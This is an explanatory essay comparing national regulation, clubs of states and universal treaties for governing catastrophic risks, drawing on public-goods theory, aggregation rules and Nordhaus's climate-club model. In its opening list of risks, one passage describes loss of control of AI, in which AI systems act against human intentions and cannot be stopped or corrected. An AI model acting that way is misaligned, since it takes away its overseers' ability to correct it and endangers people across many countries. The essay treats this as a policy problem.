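# Clubs, Treaties and National Regulation as Ways to Govern Catastrophic Risks from AI and Other Technologies

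## What are clubs, treaties and national regulation, and what risks are they meant to control?

Some technologies can harm people across the world, and no world government exists to restrain those who use them, so that task falls to states. A state can regulate at home, form a club with a few other states, or seek a treaty open to all states.

A government may want to stop companies from releasing AI systems that could help someone build a dangerous pathogen. Through national regulation, it can require developers to test their systems before release and fine those who refuse. It can do this without other countries' consent, but the law won't apply to most foreign developers. The government can also form a club with a few other states, perhaps those where the leading AI companies and chip makers work. The members can agree on the same tests and sell advanced chips only to countries that apply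 them. They can start without unwilling states, but those states may go on building the systems that worry the members. Or the government can propose a treaty that every state may sign. A treaty could cover every country, but a state that dislikes the tests can refuse to sign or bargain for weaker ones first.

National regulation means rules that a state makes and enforces on its own territory. The European Union's AI Act also counts, although it covers many states, because it binds companies directly and carries fines. A treaty is a binding agreement under international law. A club is a group of states that accept shared obligations and either reserve some benefit for members or withhold some good from non-members. The alternative to a club is a treaty open to every state.

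Governments can use more than one of these instruments. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, expect much of AI governance to happen through domestic law, alongside several international bodies, some universal and some narrow. It is harder to decide which instrument governments should mainly rely on for each risk.

### The risks

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of harm serious enough to damage human well-being across the world, up to human extinction. The definition goes back to Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which set the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of losses. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the UN's disaster-reduction office, calls those figures relatively arbitrary and lists stricter thresholds, the loss of 10%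 or 25% of the world's population. On the highest estimate, the 1918 influenza killed 100 million people, about 5.4% of humanity at the time, which is ten times the 2008 threshold for deaths but below both of the stricter ones. The looser definition is better for judging institutions, because an institution that could prevent a repeat of 1918 would be worth having.

Five risks show how differently such harm can arise and cross borders:

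- An engineered pathogen is a virus or other microbe that someone has altered, for instance to spread more easily. Infected travellers would carry it abroad whether a terrorist released it or it escaped from a laboratory.
- Nuclear weapons destroy their targets, and smoke from the burning cities could then block sunlight and disrupt food production in countries that took no part in the war.
- Solar geoengineering is the deliberate cooling of the planet, for example by spraying reflective particles high into the atmosphere. One state could begin it alone and alter temperature and rainfall for its neighbours.
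- Misuse of AI means that people use AI systems to do harm. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, pointed to systems that could already reinvent dangerous chemicals, and to AI-made cyberweapons that an attacker in one country could turn on power grids or hospitals in another.
- Loss of control of AI is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. A system with access to the internet could do damage in many countries at once, including those that had never allowed anyone to build it.

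Existing law treats these risks unevenly. Rhodes and Kemp's survey *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (2024, first published in 2019) found that international law covered nuclear weapons, though usually inadequately, and that solar geoengineering and catastrophic uses of AI had little or no governance. It also found that no central body had the power to coordinate a response to all these risks.

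### Public goods and free riding

Protection against these risks is what economists call a public good. Once somebody provides it, everybody benefits, and one person's benefit takes nothing away from another's. If one country shuts a laboratory that was about to leak a pathogen, people everywhere are safer, including those whose governments did nothing. The standard example, in Essential Scholars' *Clubs and Externalities* (2023) as in most textbooks, is national defence, because an army that protects some residents of an area protects their neighbours equally. A public good lacks excludability, which is the ability to keep people who have not paid for a good from enjoying it.

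The result is free riding, which means enjoying a public good while leaving its cost to others. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) worked out how strong this temptation is for carbon emissions. Suppose that one tonne of carbon dioxide does γ dollars of damage to the world, and that the damage falls on countries in proportion to the size of their economies. A country with a share θ of world output then suffers only θγ from its own tonne. If it considers only its own interest, it will spend at most θγ to avoid emitting that tonne. Ten equal countries acting this way would each set their effort at a tenth of the level that would be best for all of them.

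Real economies are unequal, and large ones have more reason to act. Nordhaus therefore weights each country's effort by its size, which gives an average of

γ × (θ₁² + θ₂² + θ₃² + …).

For actual national economies, the sum in brackets comes to about 0.12, so states that act alone set a carbon price at about 12% of the efficient level. A more detailed model of 12 regions gives 11%. These percentages don't apply to pathogens or AI, because the harm from free riding depends on how states' efforts combine. Carbon damage grows with each tonne emitted, whereas a single leak might be enough to cause a pandemic. But in all three cases, each state pays the full cost of its own precautions and receives only part of the benefit.

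Some of that benefit goes to people who do not exist yet and so cannot pay their share of the cost. Sundaram and Mani cite the researchers Boyd and Wilson, who call reducing catastrophic risk a global public good and argue that future generations stand to gain most from it.

A government can deal with free riders inside its own country by taxing them, but nobody has that power over countries. States are sovereign, as Nordhaus stresses, and an agreement binds only the states that consent to it, so every international agreement is in effect voluntary.

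### Buchanan's clubs, and clubs of states

The economist James Buchanan developed a theory of club goods in his 1965 article "An Economic Theory of Clubs". Marciano (2021), in *James Buchanan*, a history of the idea, defines a club good as one that many people can enjoy together and from which its providers can exclude others. People who pay for a swimming pool, for example, can share its cost and keep out anyone who doesn't pay. Libraries, museums and toll roads also fit the definition.

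Buchanan also doubted that people always free ride. Paul Samuelson and Richard Musgrave, then the leading theorists of public finance, held that each person would understate his interest in a public good, and Samuelson concluded that government had to supply it. Buchanan replied that people's behavior depends on the size of the group. In a small group, on Marciano's account, each member watches what the others do, expects to influence them, and may well contribute. In a large group, each member takes the others' behavior as given, assumes his own choice will change nothing, and doesn't contribute. Buchanan accepted that large groups need some state intervention.

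This is an argument for starting diplomacy with a small group of states, because the world's nearly 200 states look more like Buchanan's large group than his small one, and there is no higher state to step in. The analogy is limited, though, because Buchanan had in mind people who live under a common law, while a club of states has to keep non-members out itself.

Scholars of international relations borrowed the word "club" and broadened its meaning. Nye and Keohane (2001), in *Between Centralization and Fragmentation*, used "club model" for the post-war institutions of trade and money, which until recently had operated largely out of public view. Nordhaus counts both trade regimes and military alliances as clubs, because members contribute dues (low tariffs, or a share of the defence burden) and receive market access or security in return. He sets four conditions for a club to succeed: the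 members must have something to share, each must be better off even after contributing dues, they must be able to exclude or penalise outsiders without much loss to themselves, and no member should want to leave.

The condition that a club can exclude outsiders is hard to meet for catastrophic risks, because outsiders also benefit when a pandemic is prevented. A club that provides this kind of safety needs some other way to treat members better than outsiders, as Nordhaus's proposed climate club would do by putting tariffs on outsiders' goods. This differs substantially from Buchanan's clubs, whose members join for the shared good itself, such as a swimming pool.

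Everyday usage is looser still. Robert Falkner, a professor of international relations at the London School of Economics, told E&E News that for many pundits "a club is just any arrangement that is less than multilateral". For *Climate clubs*, Falkner, Nasiritousi and Reischl (2021) interviewed 24 diplomats, officials and academics who worked on climate policy, and 17 of them said they were not familiar with the concept.

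### What clubs reserve for their members

Some clubs reward members with trade, technology or money. *The strength of weakness* (2020), a study of climate clubs, describes a bargain in which the United States and the European Union would help pay for new technology in coal-dependent India and China, which would also gain access to rich markets that non-members would not have. Such rewards work only if outsiders want them enough to change what they do.

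In other clubs, called supplier groups, members agree not to sell dangerous goods or knowledge to certain outsiders. Exporters of nuclear, chemical and missile technology have formed such groups. When Ho and colleagues wrote, the closest equivalent in AI was a set of American, Japanese and Dutch export controls that kept certain AI chips and chip-making machines from China. Denying goods to outsiders can reduce a risk even if they never join, because they lack the means to cause the harm, at least until they find another seller or learn to make the goods themselves.

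A third sort of club sets shared standards. Its members might agree on safety rules for laboratories or tests for AI systems and then accept one another's certificates, a benefit reserved for members. Such groups are easy to start, but how much they change is doubtful. Falkner and colleagues describe "normative clubs", such as the Powering Past Coal Alliance, which rely on a common commitment without binding rules or sanctions. Many of these clubs have adopted goals that are thirty years away, which put no pressure on current governments unless there are interim targets. RIFS (2026), a research institute in Potsdam, credits existing climate clubs with raising awareness and exchanging technical knowledge but doubts that they can deliver rapid cuts in emissions. A group that reserves no benefits for its members is a joint pledge and does not meet the definition of a club.

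Real clubs can mix these features. A group might set a standard for AI testing, open its markets to states that meet it, and refuse chips to those that do not.

Alliances resemble clubs, and Nordhaus treats them as clubs, but they serve a different purpose from a club against catastrophic risk. Allies promise to help each other against a hostile state, and they succeed if that state leaves them alone. Members of a club against catastrophic risk also have to worry about accidents in friendly and neutral countries, and they will often want outsiders to adopt their rules.

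A treaty with few parties is not necessarily a club. Two nuclear powers can agree to cut their arsenals without giving a third state anything to gain by joining or lose by staying out. Falkner and colleagues define clubs as permanent groups with a common purpose and rules about who may belong. A club can still be based on a treaty, as is the World Trade Organization, which grew from a smaller group of trading states into a body with wide membership. Falkner and colleagues think a climate club between the United States and the European Union would also need a treaty for its sanctions to be legally binding.

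### Four measures for comparing institutions

Coverage is the share of the dangerous activity that an institution's rules reach. The number of member states can be a misleading measure of it. One person Falkner and colleagues interviewed thought a small climate group would be "a great idea" if it accounted for 80% of global emissions. A group of a hundred small emitters would cover much less.

Strictness is how far the rules make members depart from what they would have done anyway, and it is often low. Nordhaus cites a review by the economist Scott Barrett, which found that very few existing treaties on global public goods raised countries' efforts much above the level they would have chosen alone. Small groups have the same problem, because the most powerful states are seldom the most ambitious. The Major Economies Forum, for example, brought together 17 large emitters from 2009 but never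 produced an agreement on actual emission cuts.

Verification is how parties to an agreement check that others are keeping it. It differs greatly between two treaties against weapons of mass destruction. At the time of Rhodes and Kemp's survey, the body that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention had about 500 staff, an annual budget of around €70 million and a system of inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention had a support unit of three people and no verification system, because negotiations to create one had failed in the early 2000s.

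Speed is the time from the first proposal to rules in force. Klein and Patrick call negotiating and ratifying treaties painstaking, and in 2024 they judged that treaties would be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term. Narrow coalitions can move faster than treaties. Domestic law also takes time. The European Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024, but most of its provisions were set to apply two years after the Act entered into force.

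An institution rarely does well on all four. Each reluctant state that joins adds to coverage but may ask for weaker rules in return, and including inspections means governments have more to negotiate before they sign.

### Why AI makes the choice pressing in 2026

Acting early matters more for AI than for most technologies, because the number of states and companies that a club or treaty has to include may be growing. According to Klein and Patrick, a handful of countries accounted for most development of advanced AI systems and chips in 2024. A small club has its best chance of wide coverage when development is that concentrated. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that rate has held since they wrote in 2023, a model that only the richest companies could afford then would cost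 about a thirtieth as much to train in 2026. They also warned that national regulation may fail to protect even the state that adopts it, since its citizens can use foreign AI products and suffer from foreign accidents. Governments have a reason to hold back, too, because each fears that strict rules at home will let a rival take the lead.

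## Why would different risks need different institutions?

If four of five states agree to control a danger and the fifth refuses, their club may work well or achieve nothing. The result depends partly on the aggregation rule, which is how states' efforts combine into the level of safety they all receive. Some economists conclude that governments should work out which rule a risk follows before choosing between national regulation, a club and a treaty.

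Jack Hirshleifer started this line of work with *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983). Economists had traditionally assumed that the supply of a public good was the sum of what each person contributed. Hirshleifer argued that contributions could combine in other ways and that free riding would be milder or worse as a result. Todd Sandler applied the idea to problems that cross borders, and Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007), on what leads states to supply global public goods, is organised around it.

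### Three aggregation rules

Let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ be the efforts of the n states, and let X be the safety they all receive.

- Under the sum, X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. A unit of effort adds the same amount of safety whichever state supplies it.
- Under weakest link, X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), so safety equals the smallest effort. Hirshleifer's example was a dike around a circular island, where the sea comes in at the lowest stretch however high the rest may be.
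- Under best shot, X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), so safety equals the largest effort. If several laboratories look for a cure, the one that finds it has found it for everybody.

Suppose five states can each supply up to 10 units of effort. Four form a club and supply 10 units each, while the fifth supplies nothing.

| Aggregation rule | Safety achieved | Highest possible | The club of four is |
|---|---|---|---|
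| Sum | 40 | 50 | mostly effective |
| Weakest link | 0 | 10 | useless |
| Best shot | 10 | 10 | sufficient |

The four members do the same thing in each row, but what they could usefully do next differs too. Under the sum, they could make up for the missing state if they could each supply 12.5 units. Under weakest link, no extra effort of their own would help, so they would do better to spend their time on the fifth state. Under best shot, they have already done too much, because 30 of their 40 units added nothing.

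The rule also affects how tempting it is to free ride. Suppose a unit of effort costs a state 3 and each unit of safety is worth 2 to each of the five states. Under the sum, a state that supplies one unit spends 3 and gets back 2, so it refuses, although its unit would be worth 10 to the five together. Under weakest link, one more unit of safety takes a unit of effort from every state. That costs 15 in all and brings 10, so the states are right to refuse. If a unit of safety were worth 4 to each state, all five would gain by supplying it, and each would want to do its part as long as it expected the others to do theirs. For states that are alike, weakest link therefore creates no conflict between what is good for each and what is good for all, but they may still fail to supply the safety they want because they don't trust one another.

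The best-shot case is harder. At a value of 2, no state acts, for the same reason as in the sum case. At a value of 4, each state would act if no other state did, but would prefer that another state act instead.

Hirshleifer reached the same ranking in general terms. The shortfall in a public good is smaller under weakest link than under the sum, and larger under best shot. He thought this explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing his duty. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) later tested the predictions on people in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, and the results strongly confirmed them. But the players moved in sequence, while governments often have to decide without knowing what a rival has done, so the experiments probably make weakest link look better than it would be among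 governments.

### Asteroids, smallpox and emissions

Asteroid deflection is the standard example of a best-shot problem, because one state that deflects a large asteroid saves everybody. Anomaly (2009), in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, explains that a state able to build a deflection system would gain more than the system costs, even if no other state paid. Such a state therefore has a reason to act alone, though its leaders may delay in the hope that another capable state will pay. This risk suits a national programme or a small club of spacefaring states that share the cost. In Barrett's words, states can supply such goods "unilaterally or minilaterally", meaning alone or in small groups. A treaty among all states might raise more money, but it would not make the asteroid easier to move.

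Smallpox was a weakest-link problem. As long as the virus survived in one country, travellers could carry it to others, and every government had to keep vaccinating. Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, note that leaving some countries out of the global vaccination effort would have jeopardized its success. A club of rich countries could have protected its own citizens without ending the disease. Eradication required an institution that reached every country, including those whose governments could barely run a health service. According to Anomaly, Barrett suggested that a stable community of states might itself be a collective good, because a failed state can be the weakest link.

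The effect of cutting greenhouse gas emissions depends on the total cut across all countries. Anomaly gives the example of Monaco and Montenegro, which emit so little that the rest of the world can slow climate change without them. A coalition of the large emitters can therefore make most of the cuts needed, but free riders outside it gain more as its members cut more.

Damage to the ozone layer also depends on the sum of all countries' emissions, yet governments have dealt with it far better than with climate change. Barrett attributed the difference to the design of the two treaties. The Montreal Protocol, on the gases that destroy ozone, imposed trade sanctions on states that refused to comply, once enough countries had signed. The Kyoto Protocol, on climate, bound only the 38 wealthiest countries and let more than 150 others free ride. Anomaly replies that this doesn't explain why governments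 wrote such different treaties. Ozone-destroying gases had cheap substitutes and fossil fuels did not, so strict rules on carbon would have cost much more, especially for poor people. He seems right, which means that an aggregation rule can identify the states whose effort matters, but whether they make that effort depends largely on costs and penalties.

A treaty can also add very little to the total that countries contribute. In 1985 a group of European states adopted the Helsinki Protocol, which required them to cut sulphur emissions by 30% from their 1980 levels. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) reports that most of the signatories had already met the target or were well on their way to it. On average, they had made two-thirds of the cut before the treaty was drafted.

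### Mutual restraint and coordination

Barrett added two more kinds of problem, mutual restraint ("agreeing what states ought not to do") and coordination ("agreeing what states ought to do").

Restraint follows the weakest-link formula whenever one breach is enough to cause the harm, but the incentives differ from those in a vaccination campaign. A country that drops out of a campaign saves the price of the vaccine but exposes its own people to the disease. A state that builds a forbidden weapon may gain power over its neighbours, and it gains most when all of them have kept their promise. In the example above, a state did its part because it gave up 3 for a unit of safety worth 4 to it. Suppose that breaking the agreement also brings an advantage worth 5. Keeping the agreement then means giving up 8 for the same return of 4, so the state will cheat even if it trusts all the others to comply.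 Hirshleifer's fairly optimistic result about weakest link therefore does not apply here. An agreement on restraint needs verification and penalties that outweigh the advantage.

Coordination problems are much easier to solve. Carnegie Council (2007), introducing a talk by Barrett called *Why Cooperate?*, lists the setting of international time alongside asteroids, polio and climate change. Once most countries keep time in the same way, a country that does otherwise mainly inconveniences itself, so nobody has to police the agreement. Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) cite a later article by Barrett for the same contrast between agreements to cooperate, which states struggle to enforce, and coordination, which they find relatively easy. For coordination problems, a small club can write the standard and wait for other countries to adopt it, though those countries may well complain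 that they had no say.

### How AI safety divides

No single rule in this scheme fits all of AI safety, because its tasks follow different rules. The most direct attempt to sort them is *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, an Oxford-led paper in which Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) match parts of the field to three of the rules. They put research breakthroughs under best shot, unsafe development anywhere under weakest link, and the joint writing of safety assessment standards under aggregate effort, which is Barrett's name for the sum. They offer the scheme as a way to combine approaches and recommend no particular policy.

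The case for treating research as best shot is that if one laboratory finds a way to prove mathematically that an AI system will stay within set limits, others can copy it. A few rich states could pay for such work without waiting for the rest. A leading state might fund it alone for its own benefit, and other countries would be safer as a result. Blomquist and colleagues call actors in this position a "privileged group", a term from the economist Mancur Olson. They also warn that a great power acting alone may provoke its rivals to race, which could cancel part of the gain.

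But a method for controlling AI systems gives no protection against a developer who doesn't use it. Finding the method is a best-shot problem, while getting developers to use it is closer to a weakest-link problem. A research club could find a method without getting developers to use it.

States may also be unwilling to share what they find. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which work that makes AI safer also makes it more powerful. Better tools for seeing inside a model could help people supervise it, but could also help them build riskier systems. In their view, some safety work, including testing protocols, shutdown mechanisms and incident response plans, is easy to separate from gains in capability. Research on aligning AI systems with human intentions is harder to separate, because it requires an advanced understanding of how those systems work.

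*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of scientists from several regions, also lists certain verification methods, risk evaluations and risk management standards as areas where rivals could cooperate with little harm to their competitive position, much as Boeing and Airbus share information on aviation safety. A club could sensibly begin with these areas. But two governments that each see AI as a source of military power have less in common than Boeing and Airbus, which both lose customers when people become afraid to fly.

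Refraining from building a dangerous system is the hardest part of the problem. If loss of control of one system could harm people everywhere, the world's safety depends on the least careful developer. Blomquist and colleagues therefore call for monitoring in every jurisdiction where companies develop or deploy AI, which they compare with disease surveillance. The comparison fits the way the harm spreads but is misleading about motives, since no country gains an advantage from an outbreak. They recognise this difference elsewhere, describing a prisoner's dilemma in which each state hesitates to spend on safety because a competitor might put the same resources into offensive AI. This part of AI safety therefore falls under Barrett's category of mutual restraint, and it needs the verification and penalties that eradicating a disease can largely do without.

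Restraint is easier than eradication in that it requires action only from states that could build the dangerous system. The smallpox virus could survive in any country, but a country without advanced chips, or engineers who can use them, cannot build a frontier model. The formula's minimum therefore covers only the capable states. If the fifth state in the example lacked that ability, a club of the other four would already be complete. The argument for a small club on AI relies heavily on this point, and falling computing costs weaken it.

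Technical standards look like coordination in Barrett's scheme, but Blomquist and colleagues compare them with the control of ozone-destroying gases, which required the participation of countries that made the gases and countries that used them. They worry about "regulatory flight", the movement of AI development to places with lighter rules. The disagreement probably arises because "standard" covers two different things. A common format for reporting test results is coordination, because a developer gains from using the format that everyone else can read. A standard that requires developers to delay a release until they have fixed a fault costs them money, and a developer that ignores it may get to market first. A club can therefore expect the reporting format to spread by itself, but it will have to guard against developers moving elsewhere to avoid the rule on delays.

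*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, recommends shared evaluation practices and incident reporting. It says their value depends on who takes part, whether participants carry them out, and whether they cover the activities that create the hazard. It adds that rules need not be identical everywhere.

National regulation also has a place. Blomquist and colleagues point out that nuclear, aviation and food safety all began with local or national rules. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the United States tightened its own safety measures, which later fed into international standards. Blomquist and colleagues expect many AI problems, such as unreliable infrastructure, to appear locally first, and a government can deal with those at home. But this route depends on learning from accidents that people survive, which makes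 it a poor plan for catastrophes on the scale considered here.

### Between the pure rules

Arce and Sandler object that pure weakest-link and best-shot cases are uncommon among the problems states face. Much more often, they argue, the smallest effort matters most but larger efforts still help a little, which they call weaker link. Pest control works this way, and so does protection against computer viruses, where a careful user gains something even if others are careless. Under better shot, the largest effort matters most but smaller ones still help. The search for a polio vaccine produced two, by Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, and the second-best was still useful.

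The difference sounds minor, but it can bring free riding back. Arce and Sandler show this with a game between two states, each of which can supply 0, 1 or 2 units at a cost of 2 per unit. In one version, a single unit from one state is worth 2 to both of them, one unit from each is worth 4, and two units from each are worth 8. If both states supply two units, each is left with 4 after costs, and neither has a reason to change. There are six other stable outcomes, including one where neither state supplies anything, so the states need to reassure each other. In another version, a single unit from one state is worth 3. The values also rise slightly when one state supplies two units and the other supplies fewer, while the rest stay the same. Now the only stable outcomes (leaving aside random choices) are those where one state supplies one unit and is left with 1, while the other supplies none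 and gets 3. Both would prefer the outcome that gave them 4 each, but it is no longer stable because partial efforts now provide enough safety that each state would gain by supplying less.

These two states also have to settle which will contribute. If each can supply only one unit or nothing and they choose independently, the balanced solution is for each to contribute half the time, so a quarter of the time neither does. An institution can help by telling each state when it is its turn. Arce and Sandler show that both would follow such signals out of self-interest, without giving up much autonomy, although their model assumes that the states are identical.

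Sandler's slides for the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (2023) list eight such rules, including a weighted sum, in which some states' efforts count for more than others', and a threshold, below which effort achieves nothing. The club of four in the example, which contributes 40 units, would succeed completely if the threshold were 35 and fail completely if it were 45. A government that treated the problem as a plain sum would expect 80% of the benefit in both cases.

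A single risk can also involve several aggregation rules. Caparrós and Finus treat airport security against terrorists as weakest link, because attackers can choose the worst-guarded airport. Arce and Sandler class active measures against terrorist groups as better shot, because one state that breaks up a group protects all the group's possible targets. Both can be right, because the rule depends on the task. The question of which rule "terrorism" or "AI" follows is therefore too broad.

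Disagreement about values is a more serious difficulty, because all the formulas assume that every state wants X. Anomaly criticises Barrett for forgetting this when he describes bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement as global public goods. Many people have no opinion on these practices, and others may welcome them, so a ban does not clearly benefit everyone. Anomaly thinks the theory of public goods should cover only what people collectively desire, not what is desirable according to some moral theory.

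A ban on some kinds of AI development could face the same objection. Blomquist and colleagues note that a state may fear advanced AI less than it fears a competitor that has it, and that developing countries may see safety requirements as obstacles to their growth. Even the international statements that call for action on AI identify different public goods. The 2024 Venice statement, from a series of dialogues among AI scientists, centred on safety protocols and verification, while that year's Manhattan Declaration centred on scientific knowledge. Governments that cannot agree on which public good to supply are unlikely to agree on how their efforts combine. They would agree more readily on preventing deaths from an engineered pathogen than on halting a technology that some expect to make them rich.

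### Paying for the weakest link

The hopeless result for weakest link in the five-state example assumed that the fifth state's effort was fixed, but the other four could pay to raise it. Suppose again that a unit of effort costs 3, and that a unit of safety is worth 6 to each of the four club members but only 1 to the fifth state. Without payment, the fifth state supplies nothing, because it would lose 2 on every unit. If it supplied a unit, each of the four would gain 3 after its own costs, or 12 in total. They could pay the fifth state slightly more than 2 per unit, and all five would be better off.

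Caparrós and Finus show that, in general, when protection depends on the weakest link, states need an agreement only if they are unequal. Without payments between unequal states, cooperation fails. With payments, even a coalition of all states can be stable, and inequality can become an advantage. However, the kinds of inequality that make an agreement stable tend to be those where cooperation brings small gains. An earlier version of the paper, Caparrós and Finus (2016), also reviews research on aid. In some models, aid achieves more when the recipient can produce safety more cheaply than the donor, which would favour paying for local clinics or inspectors over sending foreign ones.

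The way states divide the gains may also matter. *Coordination through Bargaining in Weakest-link Games* (Baranski, Lozano and Nikiforakis, 2025) reports an experiment in which groups coordinated better when they bargained over the surplus they had produced together than when they split it equally. Bargaining can discipline people who contribute little, because the others can offer them a smaller share. States cannot divide safety from a pandemic, but they can divide money or access to technology. A club therefore has some use even for weakest-link risks, as long as it spends its rewards on the states that do least.

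One limit of aid is that donors are giving less. *Foreign Aid at a Crossroads*, from Kellogg Insight, reports that aid had its sharpest annual decline on record in 2025, although OECD donors still provided $174.3 billion. In *Financing Global Public Goods at Scale*, Club de Madrid (2026), a forum of former heads of state and government, describes the present climate as hostile to the cooperation that global public goods require.

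The other limit is that money helps a state that can't afford to cooperate more than one that doesn't want to. A few million dollars might pay for a laboratory inspectorate that a poor country wants but cannot afford. A major power that expects frontier AI to determine its future security would want much more, probably more than any club could pay.

The case for matching institutions to risks is strongest when governments apply it task by task and ask which states must take part for each task to succeed. A few states can fund AI safety research now and publish the parts that are safe to share. Halting a dangerous kind of AI system would require every state able to build it to join, including those least inclined to agree.

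## How does a club get states to join and stay?

States need a reason to join an agreement, and to stay in it, when they could enjoy the same safety from outside. Buchanan expected people in large groups to free ride, and *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding*, Nordhaus's article in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, finds the same pattern among states. Coalitions that supply global public goods tend to be either small or shallow, which he calls the small-coalition paradox.

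### Barrett's participation game

In a 2016 article, summarised in slides from Ruhr University Bochum, Scott Barrett explains the paradox with a three-stage game. First, each state decides whether to join a treaty. Next, the members decide together whether to contribute, based on what is best for them as a group. Last, each non-member decides for itself whether to contribute.

Suppose there are 100 identical states. Each contribution takes 1 unit from the contributor and gives every state, including the contributor, 0.3 units. We solve the game by starting from the last stage. A non-member never contributes, because it would give up 1 and get back only 0.3. If all k members contribute, each gives up 1 and receives 0.3 × k, so members contribute only if k is at least four (4 × 0.3 = 1.2). Three members would receive only 0.9 each, so they would not contribute.

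This determines how many states join in the first stage. With four members, each member gets 4 × 0.3 − 1 = 0.2. If one left, the other three would stop contributing and the leaver would get nothing, so all four stay. A fifth state gets 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 if it stays outside and 5 × 0.3 − 1 = 0.5 if it joins, so it stays outside, as do the other 95.

Each contribution costs 1 and brings the world 30, so the treaty's four contributions produce a net gain of 116. That is 4% of the 2,900 possible with 100 contributions. Members also gain less than outsiders, 0.2 each compared with 1.2.

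Larger coalitions form in this game only when there is less to gain. If each contribution gave every state 0.02, members would gain from contributing only once 51 states had joined. Those 51 states would achieve about half of a possible gain of 100, compared with a possible 2,900 before.

States that deal with each other year after year could in theory do better, because members can punish a deserter by cutting their own contributions. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, which applies the theory to infectious disease, points out that this punishment also harms the coalition. If 50 states are limiting emissions and one leaves, the other 49 would have to damage their own climate to punish it. Nordhaus concludes that the penalty has to come from a different area, such as trade.

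### Adding a penalty

Suppose members impose a penalty t on every state outside the club. When one state leaves a large club, the others go on contributing, so the leaver saves 1, loses the 0.3 its own contribution brought it, and incurs t. A state therefore stays if 0.3 + t is at least 1. The smallest penalty that holds all 100 states is 0.7. Each state then gets 29, and none incurs the penalty because all are members.

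This result assumes that members can see who contributes, that outsiders don't retaliate, that members lose nothing by imposing the penalty and, most importantly, that they do impose it. When one state leaves, each remaining member loses only 0.3. If a member would lose more than that by punishing the leaver, it would have a reason not to do it, unless it feared that other states would leave too. Each member would also prefer that the others do the punishing, so members can free ride on enforcement just as they can on the original task.

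The example also assumes that the penalty doesn't depend on the number of members, but a small club usually can't inflict a large penalty. Suppose each member imposes a penalty of 0.01 on a state it shuts out. A club of ten then inflicts a penalty of only 0.1, while a club of 99 inflicts 0.99. The tipping point is 70, where a state does equally well by joining the 70 others already in or staying out. Above that number the rest will want to join, and below it members will leave until four remain.

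In a club with a tipping point, joining is in each government's interest as long as enough others join too. In Barrett's terms, the penalty has turned a problem of enforcement into one of coordination, which is easier to solve. A treaty can help by delaying all obligations until a given number of states have ratified it, as the Montreal Protocol did. A government can then sign without the risk of being one of only a few contributors.

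A state can also stay in the club without doing what it promised. Canada joined the Kyoto Protocol and agreed to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, reports that by 2005 they were about 30% above that target and the government had given up on meeting it. He concludes that a treaty must attract participation, ensure compliance and require substantial cuts, and that it is easy to design one that does only one or two of these things. After the United States refused to ratify Kyoto, Canada and Japan insisted on generous credit for the carbon that their forests and land absorb, and the members eased the treaty's terms to keep states in.

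### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus estimated how large a penalty a climate club would need. His model divides the world into 15 regions, including the United States, the European Union, China and India. Club members keep their domestic carbon prices at or above an agreed target, by a tax or any other means, and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, whatever their carbon content. He tested 44 versions of the club, combining four target prices with 11 tariff rates from zero to 10%. In each version, he set the target price equal to the global damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide. He then used a computer program to search for a stable coalition, one that no region or group of regions would gain by joining or leaving.

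| Target price per tonne | Cut in emissions if all join | With no tariff | With a tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | no region joins | all or most regions join even at very low rates |
| $25 | 18% | no region joins | full participation at a rate of 2% or 3% |
| $50 | 36% | no region joins | over 90% of the possible gain at 5% |
| $100 | 72% | no region joins | full participation not reached even at 10% |

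Without tariffs, the model's result resembles what happened to the Kyoto Protocol. When Nordhaus started the model with Kyoto's original members and no penalty, every run ended with no cooperation. The actual protocol, as first designed, would have covered 63% of global emissions in 1990, but by 2012 it covered barely a fifth. *How to Fix Failing Global Climate Accords* (2020), his later article for Foreign Affairs, makes the same criticism of the 2015 Paris accord, which also relies on voluntary arrangements.

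In his example of the United States, the incentive to join comes from the tariff. The example assumes that the target is $25 and all other rich countries are in the club. Figures are in billions of dollars a year. Without a tariff, the United States gains 7.0 by staying outside and loses 1.2 by joining, so it stays outside. With a 4% tariff, staying outside costs it 15.6 in lost trade, while joining earns it 36.7 because it can charge the tariff on countries that remain outside. Overall, it then gains 35.5 by joining and loses 8.6 by staying outside, a difference of 44.1.

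Most of that difference is the 36.7 that the United States earns by penalising states outside the club. Without these earnings, it would still do better inside the club than outside, but only by 7.4. The earnings shrink as the club grows, because fewer states are left to penalise, and they would disappear if every state joined.

The club breaks down at high carbon prices because the cost of membership rises much faster than the price does. Consider a large country that bears a tenth of the world's climate damage. Joining would raise its carbon price from the $2.50 it would set alone to $25 if the right global price is $25, and from $10 to $100 if the right price is $100. In the simple version of the model, the cost of cutting emissions rises with the square of the cut, so a 72% cut costs 16 times as much as an 18% cut. The tariff on outsiders stays the same, so most regions choose to pay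 it instead of joining. That leaves few members to charge the tariff, which weakens the penalty further. At medium tariff rates, the average carbon price across the world is lower when the club aims for $100 than when it aims for $50.

Nordhaus offers the model as an extended example and warns that the danger to the world trading system has to be weighed against any gain for the climate. The model covers a single period, so it can't show whether a club would survive as its carbon price rose over the decades.

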